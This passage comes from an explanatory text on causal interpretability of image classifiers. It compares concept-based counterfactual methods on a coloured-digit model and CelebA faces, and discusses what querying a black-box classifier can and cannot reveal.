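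Hwang and colleagues trained four classifiers and estimated how each would respond if the digit or the colour were changed. Because they had written the SCM, they could compare the estimates with the true responses.

| Concepts used | Accuracy | Changing the digit | Changing the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, colour and bar | Highest | Wrong | Correct |
| Digit and bar | Intermediate | Wrong | Correct |
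| Digit and colour | Intermediate | Correct | Correct |
| Digit | Lowest | Correct | Correct |

The most accurate classifier gives the wrong answer when we change the digit, because the formula leaves the bar in place. Changing a 7 with a bar to a low digit should usually remove the bar. All four classifiers pass the colour test, because changing the colour affects no other concept.

The true answers are unknown for CelebA. Hwang and colleagues trained an attractiveness classifier that used only smiling and gender, and found that adding a smile always raised its score. When the classifier also used cheekbones, or cheekbones and an open mouth, adding a smile often did not raise the score. They consider the first result more plausible because people find smiling faces more attractive.

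This is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the classifier is linear. If a linear classifier gives smiling a single weight, a smile has to move everybody's score in the same direction. The example also shows how much getting a definite answer can limit a classifier. If its only inputs are whether someone is a man or a woman and whether they are smiling, it can distinguish just four kinds of people.

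The drawback would be particularly serious for the question about the woman's age. In the causal graph that Bjøru and colleagues used, age affects both grey hair and glasses. "What if she had been old?" would therefore have a definite answer only if the classifier used neither of them. But we wanted an explanation partly to learn whether the classifier relies on such signs.

### Reading the concepts from a photograph

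The theory assumes that the classifier receives a person's true concepts. In practice, a network has to infer them from the photograph, so the whole system's output depends on the photograph, as any black box's does. Suppose the network has learned that women in CelebA smile more often, and is slightly more likely to classify an unsmiling face as male. If a woman had not smiled, the network might have classified her gender differently. The formula does not account for this because it keeps the gender from the original photograph.

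Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in reading the concepts carry over into the counterfactual, and they leave the problem to future work. We could measure these errors by editing smiles in photographs and checking whether the network's reading of gender changes. That requires an image generator, which this kind of model was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What querying the model adds

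The impossibility result for black boxes concerns what observational data determine about a whole class of models. Someone explaining a single classifier can usually also run it on pictures that never occur in the data.

This is enough to tell the classifier that responds to the mouth from the one that responds to the eyes, if we show both a face with cheerful eyes and an unsmiling mouth. In the formula for black boxes, querying gives us the second factor, I(h(x′) = y′), for every picture we can produce. Querying also answers any question about the classifier alone, such as whether it gives two particular pictures the same label.

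Querying a classifier gives us no information about the first factor, the probability that a given picture would have arisen. If the man's eyes would have looked less cheerful without his smile, the face we just showed the classifiers is not the one that would have arisen. The two models that gave 0.3 and 0.5 contain the same classifier, so querying it cannot distinguish them. To choose between them, we would have to study faces, for example by photographing people with and without a smile.

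Bjøru and colleagues nevertheless get definite answers from a black box. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they assume what it leaves undetermined. For example, they assume that the unmodelled factors are independent of the concepts, whereas Hwang and colleagues allow factors such as mood to be related to the causes of a smile.

The definition of causal interpretability is also strict, because it treats a difference of 0.01 between two answers the same as a difference of 1. For the smiling man, the data allow any probability from 0 to 0.5 if no hidden cause links smiling and cheekbones. For the woman's photograph, the range was only 0.121 to 0.138, given the graph and the generator. Neither question has a definite answer, but the second range is narrow enough for most purposes. Replacing the classifier with one that ignores hair and glasses would remove the remaining uncertainty,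 but we would then be explaining a different classifier.
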